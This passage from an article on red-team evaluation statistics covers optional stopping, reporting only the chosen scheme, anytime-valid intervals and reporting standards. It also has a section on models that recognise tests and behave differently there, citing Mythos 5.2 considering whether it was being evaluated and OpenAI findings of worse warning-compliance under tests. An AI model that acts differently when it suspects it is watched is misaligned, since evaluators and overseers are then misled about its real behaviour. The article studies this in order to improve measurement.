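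Stopping once a batch comes back clean makes the failure rate look too low. Sixty trials without a failure put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate just below 5%. If the true rate is 5%, a batch of 60 will be clean only 4.6% of the time. But an evaluator who runs up to five batches, finding a reason to discard each one with a failure, will get a clean batch 21% of the time.

Choosing which scheme to report after seeing the results also biases the reported failure rate. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 conversations under each of four schemes, and the true failure rate is 20% under all of them. The highest of the four measured rates will be about 26% on average, and the lowest about 14%. A security company could report the highest rate and a developer the lowest, both using real data.

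The simplest remedy is to use the early results to choose a scheme, then fix the scheme and the number of trials and estimate the rate from new trials only. Adaptive searches and hand-picked worst prompts also need new trials before anyone quotes a rate for them. Kaur also recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling strategy, target rates and decision criteria before testing, so that readers can check that the evaluator didn't change them later.

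Evaluators who need the freedom to stop at any time can use an interval designed for it. Herbert Robbins published a simple one in 1970. After k failures in n independent trials, the evaluator keeps every failure rate p for which:

(n + 1) × (probability of exactly k failures in n trials if the rate is p) > 0.05

If the evaluator recalculates this range after every trial, the chance that it *ever* excludes the true rate is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The range is therefore still valid if the evaluator stops because of a failure, a deadline or a run of trials without failures.

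The resulting interval is wider. With ten failures in 50 trials, it runs from 6.5% to 40.9%, compared with 10.0% to 33.7% for the Clopper-Pearson interval. For 520 trials with no failures, the upper limit is about 1.8% instead of 0.57%. Methods aimed at one particular limit, such as the betting method in the previous section, lose much less precision. None of these intervals accounts for choosing between schemes after seeing the results, so that still requires a fresh sample.

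### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary conversations but recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and never fails in those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.2%. A larger sample will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it, because the model will still recognise the same share of tests.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's findings from testing models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. That figure doesn't show how often the model acted on its answer.

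Anthropic checked its own audits for signs that the model knew it was being tested, using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the results.

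An OpenAI study found that models behaved worse when they recognised a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have affected the results. They respected the warning in 61% of attempts when they worked out the true purpose, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

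The same study suggests that models can often tell a test from real work. In 57% to 84% of test cases, their written reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Prompts drawn from real use might therefore raise less suspicion than a list of harmful requests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly argues that replaying real conversations can reduce the artificial cues that give a test away. But when an agent uses tools during a replay, another model has to simulate the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the test. Replay may work better for ordinary chat, which has no tool replies to simulate.

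None of these works directly compares prompts from real use with prompts from a pool of harmful requests. An evaluator could make this comparison by sending both sets to the same model and counting how often its reasoning mentions that it may be being tested. The two sets should cover the same subjects, because a request for a weapon may make the model suspect a test wherever the request came from. Even then, the count would miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

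Recognition also affects comparisons with the reference models that Kaur recommends. If the target behaves well because it recognises the campaign, and the reference model doesn't recognise it, the measured q₁ will make a clean result seem like stronger evidence about the target than it is. Evaluators could look for this by comparing how often the two models mention being tested.

### What to report

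Published results often leave out basic information. Kaur reviewed nine reports from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a rate of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness. To interpret a failure rate, a reader needs at least:

- the model version and settings, including the system prompt and any outside filters
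- the source of the prompts and the exact rule for choosing them, including any graph, weights or search model
- what counts as one trial, with the numbers of trials and failures in that unit
- the interval and how the evaluator calculated it, with an allowance for near-duplicate prompts
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, its estimated error rates, and the number of human labels behind them
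- when the evaluator fixed the scheme and the stopping rule, and the results of any other schemes they tried
- for a campaign, how often it succeeds against a model known to fail and against one accepted as safe
- how often the target mentioned being tested, and its failure rate with and without those trials
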